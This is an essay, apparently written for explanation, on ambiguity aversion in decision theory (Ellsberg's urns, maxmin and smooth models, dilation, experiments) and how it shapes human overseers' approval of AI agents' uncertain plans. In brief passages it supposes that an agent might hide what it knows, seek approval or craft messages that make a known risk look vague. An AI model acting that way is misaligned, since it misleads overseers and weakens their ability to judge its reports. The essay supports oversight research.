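# Ambiguity aversion in human oversight of AI systems that report uncertainty

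## Known and unknown risks, and where an overseer meets them

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a known risk over one whose probability is vague, when the best single estimate of each risk does not justify it. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, at first with imaginary bets on coloured balls. It matters for AI oversight because many AI systems now report how sure they are of an answer, or how likely an action is to go wrong. An overseer, meaning anyone who approves, refuses, rates or relies on what an AI system proposes, then has to decide what to do with that report. Few researchers have tested ambiguity aversion towards AI systems directly, so arguments about it usually start from the older work on bets.

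In that work, *risk* is uncertainty with a known probability, such as a 10% chance of failure, and *ambiguity* is uncertainty whose probability is unknown or known only roughly. Decision theorists use "ambiguous" to describe the evidence behind a probability rather than, as in everyday English, a remark with two meanings, so a clearly phrased probability can still be ambiguous.

### Ellsberg's two urns

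In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 of each, which the bettor can confirm. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball pays $100, and a wrong one pays nothing. Within either urn, people typically did not care which colour they bet on. But most preferred to bet on Urn II, whether they were betting on red or black.

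These answers conflict with a theory about what bets reveal. Frank Ramsey had proposed in the 1920s that a person who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow treats rain as more likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a set of axioms, and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they had given every event a probability. Under Savage's axioms, a person who prefers Urn II for a bet on red, and also for a bet on black, must give each color in Urn I a probability below one half. But Urn I contains only red and black balls, so the two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half.

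Ellsberg also varied the amount of evidence by supposing that the bettor had already drawn two balls from Urn I, one of each colour, or four balls, two of each. People were then somewhat less reluctant to bet on Urn I, but they would still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II. A small minority instead chose the unknown urn both times, which also violates the axioms.

### The three-colour choice, step by step

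Ellsberg's second example uses only one urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The bettor chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
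| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III, preferring the known chance in each pair. They do so even though, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, the known chance is the midpoint of the vague chance's range, and nothing suggests that black outnumbers yellow or the reverse.

To see why no set of probabilities fits, suppose a person assigns red, black and yellow the probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, which add up to 1. All four bets offer the same prize, so the person should take the bet with the better chance of winning.

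1. Choosing I over II means that *r* > *b*.
2. Choosing IV over III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
3. Taking *y* away from both sides of the second line leaves *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first.

A person who suspects that black is rare might set *r* = 1/3, *b* = 1/4 and *y* = 5/12. Bet I is then better than bet II. But if black is rare, yellow is common, so bet III wins with probability 3/4 and bet IV with probability only 2/3, and the person should choose bet III over bet IV. If *b* = 1/3, the bets in each pair are equally good. Unusual caution about money can't explain choosing bets I and IV either, because $100 is worth the same to the person in all four bets and so drops out of the comparison.

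The example challenges an axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow (nothing), and so do bets III and IV ($100). The choice within each pair therefore matters only if the ball is red or black, and in that case both pairs offer the same choice. So the yellow column should not affect anyone's preference. It does because adding yellow to black produces a group of exactly 60 balls, while adding yellow to red turns the one group whose size the bettor knew into a group of unknown size.

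Fear of the worst payoff cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same worst result, $0, and the same best result. People could be judging each bet by its worst possible *probability* of winning, which would explain the pattern, but other formal theories fit the same choices without singling out the worst case.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, from colleagues and others, with no money at stake. On their own, these answers would be weak evidence of how often people choose this way, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experimenters confirmed the typical pattern. Ellsberg also wanted to know whether thoughtful people would take their answers back once they saw the conflict with the axioms. Some, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, followed the axioms from the start. Others wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over, including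 Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him.

### Keynes and Knight

Forty years earlier, John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, had separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes illustrated this with nearly the same urns: the chance of a white ball is one half both when the proportions are known to be equal and when they are unknown, but the first judgement rests on more evidence. He also distinguished weight from the spread of possibilities. In one of his examples, fresh evidence rules out the middle values of a quantity and leaves the extremes, so a person knows more but faces a wider spread. Keynes was unsure that weight had much practical significance, and he found no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence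 and act. An overseer who can always ask an AI system for one more test has the same difficulty deciding when to stop.

The terms come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. The distinction mattered to business because an insurer can pool known risks and nearly eliminate them. But Knight thought it would not affect how people made a single decision, because they would form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. Ellsberg found that Knight had even discussed an urn of unknown proportions and concluded that a bettor would have to treat the colours as equally likely. Most of Ellsberg's respondents did so when choosing between colours, but stopped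 when they could also choose an urn with known proportions.

Ellsberg treated ambiguity as a property of a person's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". Even a large body of evidence can be ambiguous if the experts who compiled it disagree. His examples from outside gambling were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The behaviour of a newly released AI system on a task it has not done before seems to be another example.

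### Two plans with equal benefits

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, has to move a company's records to a new database. It offers its overseer two plans with equal benefits. Plan A has a 10% chance of data loss, and Plan B has a chance "somewhere between 2% and 14%", with a midpoint of 8%.

If the overseer has no reason to lean towards either end of the range, 8% is the best single estimate for plan B, and plan B is the better choice. An overseer who picks plan A because plan B's odds are vague is showing ambiguity aversion, and accepts an average of two extra losses in every hundred such decisions. But an overseer might instead pick plan A because this agent has often been too optimistic before, and they think the true figure is near the top of the range. If the true figure were either 2% or 14%, the overseer would have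 to think 14% more than twice as likely as 2% for the best estimate for plan B to exceed plan A's 10%.

A single draw from an urn does not show how an unknown risk affects repeated runs. Over a hundred runs, plan A will lose data about ten times. If the same unknown rate applies to every run of plan B, it might lose data about two times or about fourteen, and pooling the runs does not remove that uncertainty. An overseer who answers for the total therefore has an ordinary reason to accept somewhat higher expected losses in exchange for a narrower range of totals.

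The plans differ from the urns in three other ways that affect how well Ellsberg's result applies to them. Ellsberg's bettor can count the balls in Urn II, but the overseer has to rely on the agent's report of 10%, so plan A is a known risk only to the extent that the report is reliable. Ellsberg also noted that people who can choose both the colour and the urn could toss a coin to pick the colour, which gives them exactly an even chance in Urn I whatever it contains. The overseer can't do this with plan B, because there is no way to bet on losing the data. Finally, the plans involve a possible loss rather than a prize.

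### What exactly is vague

An AI system's report can be vague about three things that are easily confused. The first is the chance of the outcome, as in plan B, where the evidence supports a range rather than a single number. Engineers would call this *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the system's lack of knowledge, as opposed to *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. A draw from Urn I involves both kinds, and a draw from Urn II involves only the aleatoric kind. Trial runs on copies of the database might narrow plan B's range to between 7% and 9%, but a chance of failure of about 8% would remain.

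An agent may report a precise 10% when nobody has checked how its earlier estimates turned out, so its reliability has to be judged separately. The usual check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the plans to which the agent gave a 10% chance of data loss, about one in ten should have lost data. Checking this takes many cases, because a single loss neither confirms nor refutes an estimate of 10%, and a good record on routine jobs may not carry over to an unusual one. A calibrated agent can also be uninformative. If a tenth of all plans lose data, an agent that reports 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help an overseer choose between plans.

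Vague wording can also leave an overseer uncertain. "A small chance of data loss" could mean 1% or 15%, even if the system's own estimate is exactly 8%. The overseer can resolve this by asking for the number. Asking won't resolve plan B's range, which calls for more testing of the plan, or an unproven 10%, which calls for checking the agent's record. Only the range and the unproven 10% involve ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense, although a reader who has only the vague phrase may be in much the same position.

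### The overseer's three jobs

In one job, the overseer relies on a system's advice but makes the decision, as when a doctor reads its estimate of the chance that a tumour is malignant or an analyst reads its forecast. Researchers often measure this reliance as *weight on advice*, which runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. (Keynes's "weight" is unrelated.) Someone who first put the chance of data loss at 20%, heard 10% from the agent and settled on 15% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

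Approving actions is different because the AI system will act on the answer. The overseer of the two plans can choose A or B, but can usually also refuse both or pass the question to someone more senior. Refusal often looks like the *safe default*, the option whose result depends least on what is unknown, but it has risks too, because the old database may be failing.

The remaining job is rating answers, and it has the most far-reaching effects. Developers train many language models partly on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those marks, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A preference that raters share can therefore shape the model's answers. If raters tended to favour an answer with "10%" over one with "between 2% and 14%", training would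 push the model towards single numbers, even where the evidence supports only a range, which is called *false precision*. We can't infer from bets on Ellsberg's urns whether raters do favour such answers, because judging a piece of text is different from choosing between gambles.

### Three attitudes that look similar

People most often confuse ambiguity aversion with risk aversion. Someone who takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 is averse to risk, and they know every probability in that choice. In a single choice between the two plans, risk aversion gives no reason to prefer plan A. Data loss is equally bad under both, so a risk-averse overseer should prefer the plan with the lower chance of it, which is plan B on the best estimates.

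Distrust of algorithms is a reluctance to follow advice because a machine produced it. It should count against both plans, since the same agent estimated both. A researcher could test for it by showing two groups of overseers the same range, attributed to the agent for one group and to a human engineer for the other. If both groups avoid plan B equally, distrust of algorithms does not explain why they avoid it.

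Dislike of bad news is harder to separate from ambiguity aversion, because the range for plan B includes the most alarming figure, 14%. Ellsberg's bettors could win $100 and lose nothing, yet most still avoided the unknown urn, which is some evidence that people avoid ambiguity even when they face no loss. The agent could instead report the chance that the data survive, which is 90% under plan A and between 86% and 98% under plan B. An overseer who only disliked hearing about losses should then find plan B easier to accept, while one who is averse to ambiguity would still prefer plan A.

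## How theories of choice weigh a range against a single number

An overseer must choose between plan A, which has a 10% chance of data loss, and plan B, which has a chance somewhere between 2% and 14%. This requires turning plan B's range into something comparable with a single number. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so, and they don't all lead to the same choice here. Let losing the data have a utility of −1 and keeping it a utility of 0, so that a plan's expected utility is minus its probability of loss.

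### Expected utility and the worst case

Under *expected utility*, the theory behind Savage's axioms, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

V(plan) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Expected utility theory requires a single probability for each outcome. If the overseer uses the midpoint of plan B's range, plan B scores −0.08 and plan A scores −0.10, so the overseer chooses plan B. The width of the range does not affect the score, which would be the same if the agent had reported exactly 8% or a range of 0% to 16%.

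Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, gave up the single probability. They suggested that a person who bets on an urn of unknown proportions has too little information to settle on one distribution. The person therefore considers a whole set of distributions, and judges each bet by the least favourable one. This is the *maxmin rule*:

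V(plan) = min E*ₚ*[u(plan)], taken over every distribution *p* in the set C

If C covers everything from 2% to 14%, plan B scores −0.14 against −0.10 for plan A, and the overseer chooses plan A.

A maxmin overseer judges a range only by its top, and so would treat a 0% to 14% chance of losing the data as no better than a known 14%. The overseer would accept a known 13% chance of loss to avoid that range, even though its midpoint is 7%. Few people would defend that much caution for a decision that comes up every day.

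Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule from axioms, most of them standard. Their main change is to *independence*, the requirement that mixing two options with the same third option (by a lottery with known chances) never reverses a preference between them. They require this only when the third option gives the same result whatever happens, because a varying result might offset the uncertainty in one of the two options but not the other. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn is one such mixture. They proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if by the maxmin rule with some set C, and that the person's choices determine C uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options.

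C comes from the overseer's choices, and the theorem does not tie it to the range the agent reported. One overseer who reads "between 2% and 14%" may act as if the worst case were 9%, and another as if it were 30%. When they choose differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the odds or about how much caution the odds deserve.

### Rules between the midpoint and the worst case

A simple way to soften the maxmin rule is to give some weight to the best case as well. Under *alpha-maxmin*, which goes back to work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, a number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the worst case:

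V(plan) = α × (worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility)

For plan B this gives a chance of loss of 14α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 12α per cent. That is 8% at α = 1/2, the same as the midpoint, and 14% at α = 1, the maxmin figure. The overseer prefers plan A when 2 + 12α is more than 10, so α must be above 2/3. With a narrower range around the same midpoint, the overseer would need a stronger aversion to ambiguity to prefer plan A. If the agent reported 5% to 11%, α would have to exceed 5/6, and if it reported 7% to 9%, the overseer would prefer plan B at every value of α.

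Alpha-maxmin still ignores everything between the two ends, including any view the overseer has about which part of the range is more likely. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, brought that view back in. Their formula takes an expectation twice:

V(plan) = E*μ*[ φ( E*π*[u(plan)] ) ]

Here π is a possible distribution of outcomes, and μ is the probability the person assigns to each π being the right one. The function φ represents the person's attitude to not knowing which is right. If φ is a straight line, the two stages reduce to one and the person maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave (bends downwards), a spread in the possible expected utilities makes the person value the plan less, even when the average stays the same.

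Suppose the overseer thinks plan B's chance of loss is either 2% or 14%, perhaps because two engineers gave those figures and seem equally credible. Let φ(u) = −exp(−*k*u), where a larger *k* means more ambiguity aversion.

1. Plan A has an expected utility of −0.10, so its value is −exp(0.10*k*).
2. Plan B has an expected utility of −0.02 or −0.14, so its value is −½[exp(0.02*k*) + exp(0.14*k*)].
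3. Plan A is better when ½[exp(0.02*k*) + exp(0.14*k*)] is greater than exp(0.10*k*).
4. Divide both sides by exp(0.10*k*) and write *x* for exp(0.04*k*). The condition becomes *x* + 1/*x*² > 2, which holds once *x* passes 1.618, or *k* passes about 12.

The same calculation gives, for any *k*, the precise chance of loss that the overseer would find exactly as bad as plan B:

| *k* | Equally bad precise chance of loss |
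|---|---|
| close to 0 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% |
| 12 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 11.0% |
| 50 | 12.6% |
| 100 | 13.3% |

As *k* grows without limit, the figure approaches 14%, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. Values of *k* are meaningful only relative to the utility scale. If losing the data had a utility of −100 instead of −1, the threshold would be about 0.12.

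The threshold depends on how likely the overseer thinks the values inside the range are. If every value from 2% to 14% seems equally likely, rather than just the two ends, *k* has to reach about 38 before the overseer prefers plan A. The reported range and its midpoint are the same in both cases, and an overseer following maxmin or alpha-maxmin would treat the two cases alike.

Klibanoff and colleagues mainly wanted to separate what a person knows from how the person feels about not knowing more. They objected that the set C in the maxmin rule mixes the two, so a larger set might reflect worse information, more caution, or both. A company could help an overseer who has poor information by testing the plan further, but more tests might do little for an overseer who would treat even a narrow range as if its highest value were certain.

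### Measuring aversion and insensitivity separately

In 2018 Aurélien Baillon and co-authors published a way to measure people's attitudes to ambiguity without knowing their beliefs, so that a pessimistic estimate is not mistaken for ambiguity aversion. Henkel (2022) used this method and describes it in detail in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*.

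It starts from *matching probabilities*. Suppose a researcher offers the overseer a choice between €10 if the agent finishes the migration within an hour and €10 with a known probability, and varies that probability until the overseer is indifferent between the two offers. That probability is the overseer's matching probability for the agent finishing within an hour. Because both offers pay the same prize, the overseer's attitude to risk does not affect the matching probability.

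One matching probability is not enough. A figure of 0.30 could come from a person who believes the chance is 30% and is neutral to ambiguity, or from one who believes it is 40% and is averse. So the researcher divides the possible results into three events, such as under one hour, one to three hours, and over three hours, and finds the matching probability of each event and of each pair. Whatever the overseer believes about the three events, their probabilities average 1/3 and those of the pairs average 2/3, so the beliefs cancel. If *s* is the average matching probability of the single events and *c* that of the pairs, the two indices are:

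- aversion: *b* = 1 − *c* − *s*
- insensitivity: *a* = 3 × [1/3 − (*c* − *s*)]

Four invented overseers show how the indices come apart:

| Overseer | *s* | *c* | Aversion *b* | Insensitivity *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Averse only | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Insensitive only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The averse overseer marks every event down by the same amount, while the insensitive overseer treats all events as closer to fifty-fifty, marking unlikely ones up and likely ones down. This second pattern is called *ambiguity-generated insensitivity*, and it can appear in real answers too. In a Dutch panel, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, found average matching probabilities of 0.36 for a large rise in a stock index, 0.36 for a fall of more than 5%,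 and only 0.42 for one or the other. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, improved the indices by using other groups of events in which beliefs cancel out.

Insensitivity can look like aversion when an overseer considers an unlikely loss. If matching probabilities rise in a straight line with belief *p*, they equal (1 − *a*)*p* + (*a* − *b*)/2. The overseer who is only insensitive then treats a vague 8% chance of data loss like a known 25%, and picks plan A. But suppose the old database is about to fail, and plan A offers a 10% chance of *saving* the data while plan B offers between 2% and 14%. The insensitive overseer treats plan B's 8% as a 25% chance of saving the data and picks plan B, although its best estimate is lower than plan A's. The overseer who is only averse picks plan A both times. A company therefore could not tell which kind of overseer it has from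 a record of refusals on low-risk jobs.

In a version of alpha-maxmin that Henkel sets out, *a* equals the width of the range the person perceives, and *b* equals (2α − 1) times that width. The last overseer in the table would perceive a width of 0.4 and have an α of 0.75. Henkel also asked people how precise they thought their probability estimates were. Those who reported wider ranges were more insensitive but no more averse, which supports treating *a* as a measure of perception and *b* as a measure of taste.

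### When new information makes a range wider

So far the overseer has made one choice with fixed information. In practice an AI agent sends further messages while it works, and the overseer has to revise the range. The standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives, is to update each distribution in the set separately and keep all the results:

P(X | E) = { *p*(X | E) : *p* in P and *p*(E) > 0 }

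Most messages that an overseer would ask for make the range narrower, but some make it wider. For example, plan A has a known 10% chance of data loss. The agent runs a check that flags every run that will lose data, but also flags an unknown share of safe runs, between 10% and 50%. If the check raises a flag, the chance of loss is at least 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, and at most 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or 53%. The flag raises the chance of loss in either case, but it also replaces a precise estimate with a vague one.

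Philosophers call widening of this kind *dilation*, and usually keep the word for cases where the range grows whichever message arrives. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn, then says only whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. Before the message, the chance of heads is exactly one half. If a fraction *r* of the balls are red, heads with red has probability *r*/2 and tails with black has probability (1 − *r*)/2. The chance of heads is then *r* after "match" and 1 − *r* after "no match", and either could be anything from 0 to 1. Every distribution in the set gives heads the same probability before the message, but they differ in how the message changes it, and the initial range of "exactly one half" does not show that difference. A sender with a stake in the decision might use messages of this kind to make a known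 risk look vague.

Widening the range becomes a problem when it changes what a person wants to do. A repair decision can have the same structure as Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Suppose a migration has stopped, and the probability that a disk fault caused it is known to be 1/3. The remaining 2/3 is split between a format error and a network fault in unknown proportions. The overseer can order a disk repair or a format repair, and a network fault will clear up under either.

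| | Chance that the disk repair works | Chance that the format repair works |
|---|---|---|
| Before any message | between 1/3 and 1 | 2/3 |
| After "it is not the network" | between 1/3 and 1 | between 0 and 2/3 |

Before the message, a maxmin overseer compares 1/3 with 2/3 and plans to order the format repair. If the agent then reports that the network is not the cause, the overseer compares 1/3 with 0 and orders the disk repair. Yet the overseer knew from the start that the choice of repair would matter only if the network was not at fault. This switch violates *dynamic consistency*, which means acting after a message as one planned to before receiving it. An overseer with a single probability for each cause would never switch, because ruling out the network leaves the ratio between the other two probabilities unchanged.

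### What a cautious overseer has to give up

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, used reversals like this one to argue that the typical choices in Ellsberg's problems are irrational. They borrowed a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analyzed, with no new information. Some of Ellsberg's respondents had already stood by their choices after such an analysis, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought people should also see what the same preference leads to over several steps.

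An overseer who does not foresee the switch can make a choice that is certain to waste money. Suppose the overseer can either take the disk repair now for free or pay a small fee to choose a repair after the diagnosis. The overseer pays the fee, planning to choose the format repair. If the diagnosis rules out the network, the overseer switches to the disk repair. If it does not, either repair would work. In both cases, the overseer gets the same result as the free disk repair would have given, but has paid the fee.

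An overseer who does foresee the switch can avoid that loss by ordering the format repair at once, without hearing the diagnosis, and might even pay not to hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein found this especially strange because people are usually averse to ambiguity because they lack information, which should make information more valuable to them.

Overseers could also stick to their plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answered this suggestion with an example about sunk costs, money that a person has spent and cannot get back. In the repair job, suppose a successful repair is worth $100 and network faults now clear up only if the company has bought a support contract. A maxmin overseer values the job at about $67 minus the fee with the contract and the format repair, and at about $33 with the disk repair and no contract. If the fee is $30, the first option is worth about $37, so the overseer buys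 the contract and plans the format repair. If the fee is $40, the overseer doesn't buy the contract and plans the disk repair. Now suppose the agent reports that the network is not to blame, so the contract no longer matters. Two overseers who were offered these different fees now face the same fault with the same information, but if they stick to their plans, they order different repairs because of a fee that one of them paid earlier.

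Other theorists have tried to preserve dynamic consistency by changing how people update. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that a person should discard the distributions that would upset the original plan. In the repair job, an overseer who had planned the format repair would discard every distribution in which a format error has a probability below 1/6. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that this changes beliefs to suit a plan, when beliefs should change only in response to facts. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead limited their theory to sets of beliefs and messages that cannot produce a reversal. For instance, learning whether the network is at fault can produce a reversal, while learning whether the disk is at fault cannot. But an overseer can't always choose which of these the agent will find out.

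Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepted nearly all the examples but denied that they show irrationality. He pointed out that a theorist cannot combine complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity with both dynamic consistency and *consequentialism*, which means choosing only by what can still happen. Savage's sure-thing principle guarantees the last two together, but Ellsberg's choices violate that principle, so a theorist must give up at least one of the three. Siniscalchi would keep consequentialism and drop dynamic consistency, for people who foresee their own reversals. On his account, the overseer who refuses the diagnosis values information, but values being tied to the original plan more. If the overseer could commit to the format repair in advance, the diagnosis would do no harm and they would have no reason to avoid it.

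Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They argued that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a craving that reasoning will not remove, whereas someone who fears how they will later interpret the evidence can just change how they reason. Siniscalchi replied that the critics are the ones who should be embarrassed, if anyone should, because a person who still has these preferences after thinking them over has passed the test that both sides accept.

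Mukerji, one of the three economists behind the smooth model, replied in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009) that many of the arguments do not apply to newer theories, and that Ellsberg's bets are poor examples of reasonable aversion to ambiguity. The trade-off that Siniscalchi describes follows from Ellsberg's choices themselves, so it remains whatever formula a theory uses, though particular examples may fail against particular theories.

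Given this part of the dispute, it is hard to call an overseer mistaken for being cautious about a single approval. It is easier to criticise an overseer who approves a course of action, reverses it after a message that was always going to arrive, and bears the losses from both decisions. An organisation could prevent some of these reversals by writing down in advance what to do after each possible diagnosis, which would give the overseer the commitment that Siniscalchi thinks they lack.

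### Caution as a habit, and caution for want of evidence

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggested that people avoid vague odds out of habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds than the person who takes it, or can influence them. Being wary of such bets is sensible, and people may carry that wariness over to urns that nobody has rigged. In support, they cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the participants who correctly combined the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it. This looks like evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, but a defender of the smooth model could read it differently, since a person with a curved φ also does not merge two stages of uncertainty into one.

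If a habit of wariness explains the choices, whether that caution is a mistake depends on where the range came from. The overseer gains nothing by assuming the worst when the range reflects gaps in everyone's knowledge, as with a database that nobody has tried to move before. But wariness is reasonable when the agent may know more than it has reported and its training gives it some incentive to seek approval, because the best estimate is then nearer the top of the range.

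Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite gave a different defense of caution in 2009. They argued that a rational person needs reasons for a belief, and that consistency with Savage's axioms does not supply any. Someone with no evidence for one prior over another would have to invent one to obey the axioms, and inventing one is not obviously more rational than admitting ignorance. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys economists' theories of beliefs that no single prior can express.

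By this standard, calling the choice of plan A a mistake requires evidence for the 8%. The overseer has that evidence if the agent has a long record on similar jobs and the true rate has usually fallen near the middle of its ranges. In that case, refusing plan B just because its range is wide looks wrong. If the agent has only given two limits, using the midpoint is just a convention. But the overseer then has no better grounds for assuming 14%, and needs some further reason to give that end of the range more weight.

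### Should a belief be a single number?

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about beliefs. James Joyce argued in 2010 that unspecific evidence calls for an unspecific belief, which a set of probability functions represents better than a single function does. On this view, someone who believes that plan B has a chance of exactly 8%, when the evidence supports anything from 2% to 14%, is claiming more than the evidence justifies.

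Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational people always have single-number probabilities. His argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other to a person who knows about both in advance. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so turning both down is foolish.

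A person with a single probability *p* for the claim never wants to refuse both bets, because bet A has a positive expected value when *p* is below 0.6 and bet B has one when *p* is above 0.4. But a person whose probability is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, and who judges each bet on its own by the worst case, refuses both. Bet A's worst expected value is −$5 and bet B's is −$7.50. The person therefore gives up the sure $5 that comes from accepting both. Elga considered the ways a defender of ranges might rule this out and found none satisfactory.

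The outcome depends largely on whether the bettor judges each bet on its own. A maxmin bettor who looks ahead will see that, after accepting bet A, accepting bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst case of −$5, and so will take both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule of maximising the lowest expected utility against Elga's objection, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argued that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss went further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that decisions spread over time are evidence for imprecise beliefs, once we recognise how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are.

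Elga's argument concerns perfectly rational people, so it does not show that an ordinary overseer who thinks in ranges has made an avoidable error. But it shows why a company might review overseers' decisions together. Suppose an agent proposes two changes to a company's servers. One gains $15,000 if traffic falls next month and loses $10,000 if it rises, and the other does the reverse. A single overseer who sees both proposals can approve the pair and gain $5,000 either way. If two overseers each see only one proposal, each may refuse for reasons that seem sound, because neither can take the other change into account.

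## When people avoid vague odds and when they seek them

Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model can all describe an overseer who avoids plan B, but only experiments can show how common such overseers are. Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on choices between known and vague odds, using urns, stock prices, football results and disease figures. These experiments did not involve AI systems, so applying their results to an overseer is an extrapolation. The results are also less uniform than the term "ambiguity aversion" suggests, because many people hardly care whether odds are vague, and some prefer vague odds.

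### How many people avoid an unknown urn

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested 501 people and gave 72 of them a choice much like Ellsberg's two urns. Each person first picked a colour without knowing what it was for. They then chose between two bags of 100 chips, one split evenly between two colours and the other with an unknown mixture. Drawing the winning colour paid €20. Of the 72, 61% chose the evenly split bag.

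People who don't care about ambiguity still have to pick a bag, so a single choice can't identify them. Kocher and colleagues also varied the known chance of winning in steps of five percentage points and recorded where each person switched bags. The median person treated the unknown bag like a known 48% chance, and 63% of people switched close enough to 50% to be consistent with not caring about ambiguity. Of the 26 people with a clearer attitude, 22 had chosen the known bag.

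Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, also found that a large majority of people were neutral and few were averse or seeking. But the count depends on how strictly researchers define neutrality. Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni (2023), in *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction*, counted Italian students as neutral only if their aversion index was exactly zero. In one group of 42 who faced Ellsberg's three-colour urn, 25 were averse, 16 seeking and only one neutral. The index averages six answers, so a small error in any of them moves a person away from zero. Kocher and colleagues' steps, by contrast, were too coarse to detect slight aversion. The journal version of their paper has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018).

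A better way to sort people is to test them repeatedly. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, an earlier version of their paper on the Dutch panel, used up to six surveys of 2,177 adults. Participants chose between bets on a stock index and lotteries with known odds. The researchers sorted them into four types and estimated how often a typical member of each would choose the stock bet when they thought it exactly as likely to win as the lottery:

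| Type | Share of people | Both win 25% of the time | Both win 50% of the time | Both win 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to expected utility | 30% | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | 93% | 64% | 24% |

The remaining 20% answered so erratically that their choices revealed little about their attitudes. If overseers resembled this Dutch sample, about a quarter of them would be clearly averse to ambiguity, and nearly as many would tend to seek it. All three types in the table became less willing to take the vague bet as winning became more likely, and even the averse type slightly preferred it when the chance of winning was only 25%.

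### A vague small risk and a vague large one

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, surveyed the experimental work and described a fourfold pattern:

| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | people seek vague odds | people avoid vague odds |
| Loss | people avoid vague odds | people seek vague odds |

Ambiguity-generated insensitivity can produce all four results, because people with this insensitivity overrate vague small chances and underrate vague large ones. Overrating a chance makes a gain more attractive and a loss more worrying, and underrating it does the reverse.

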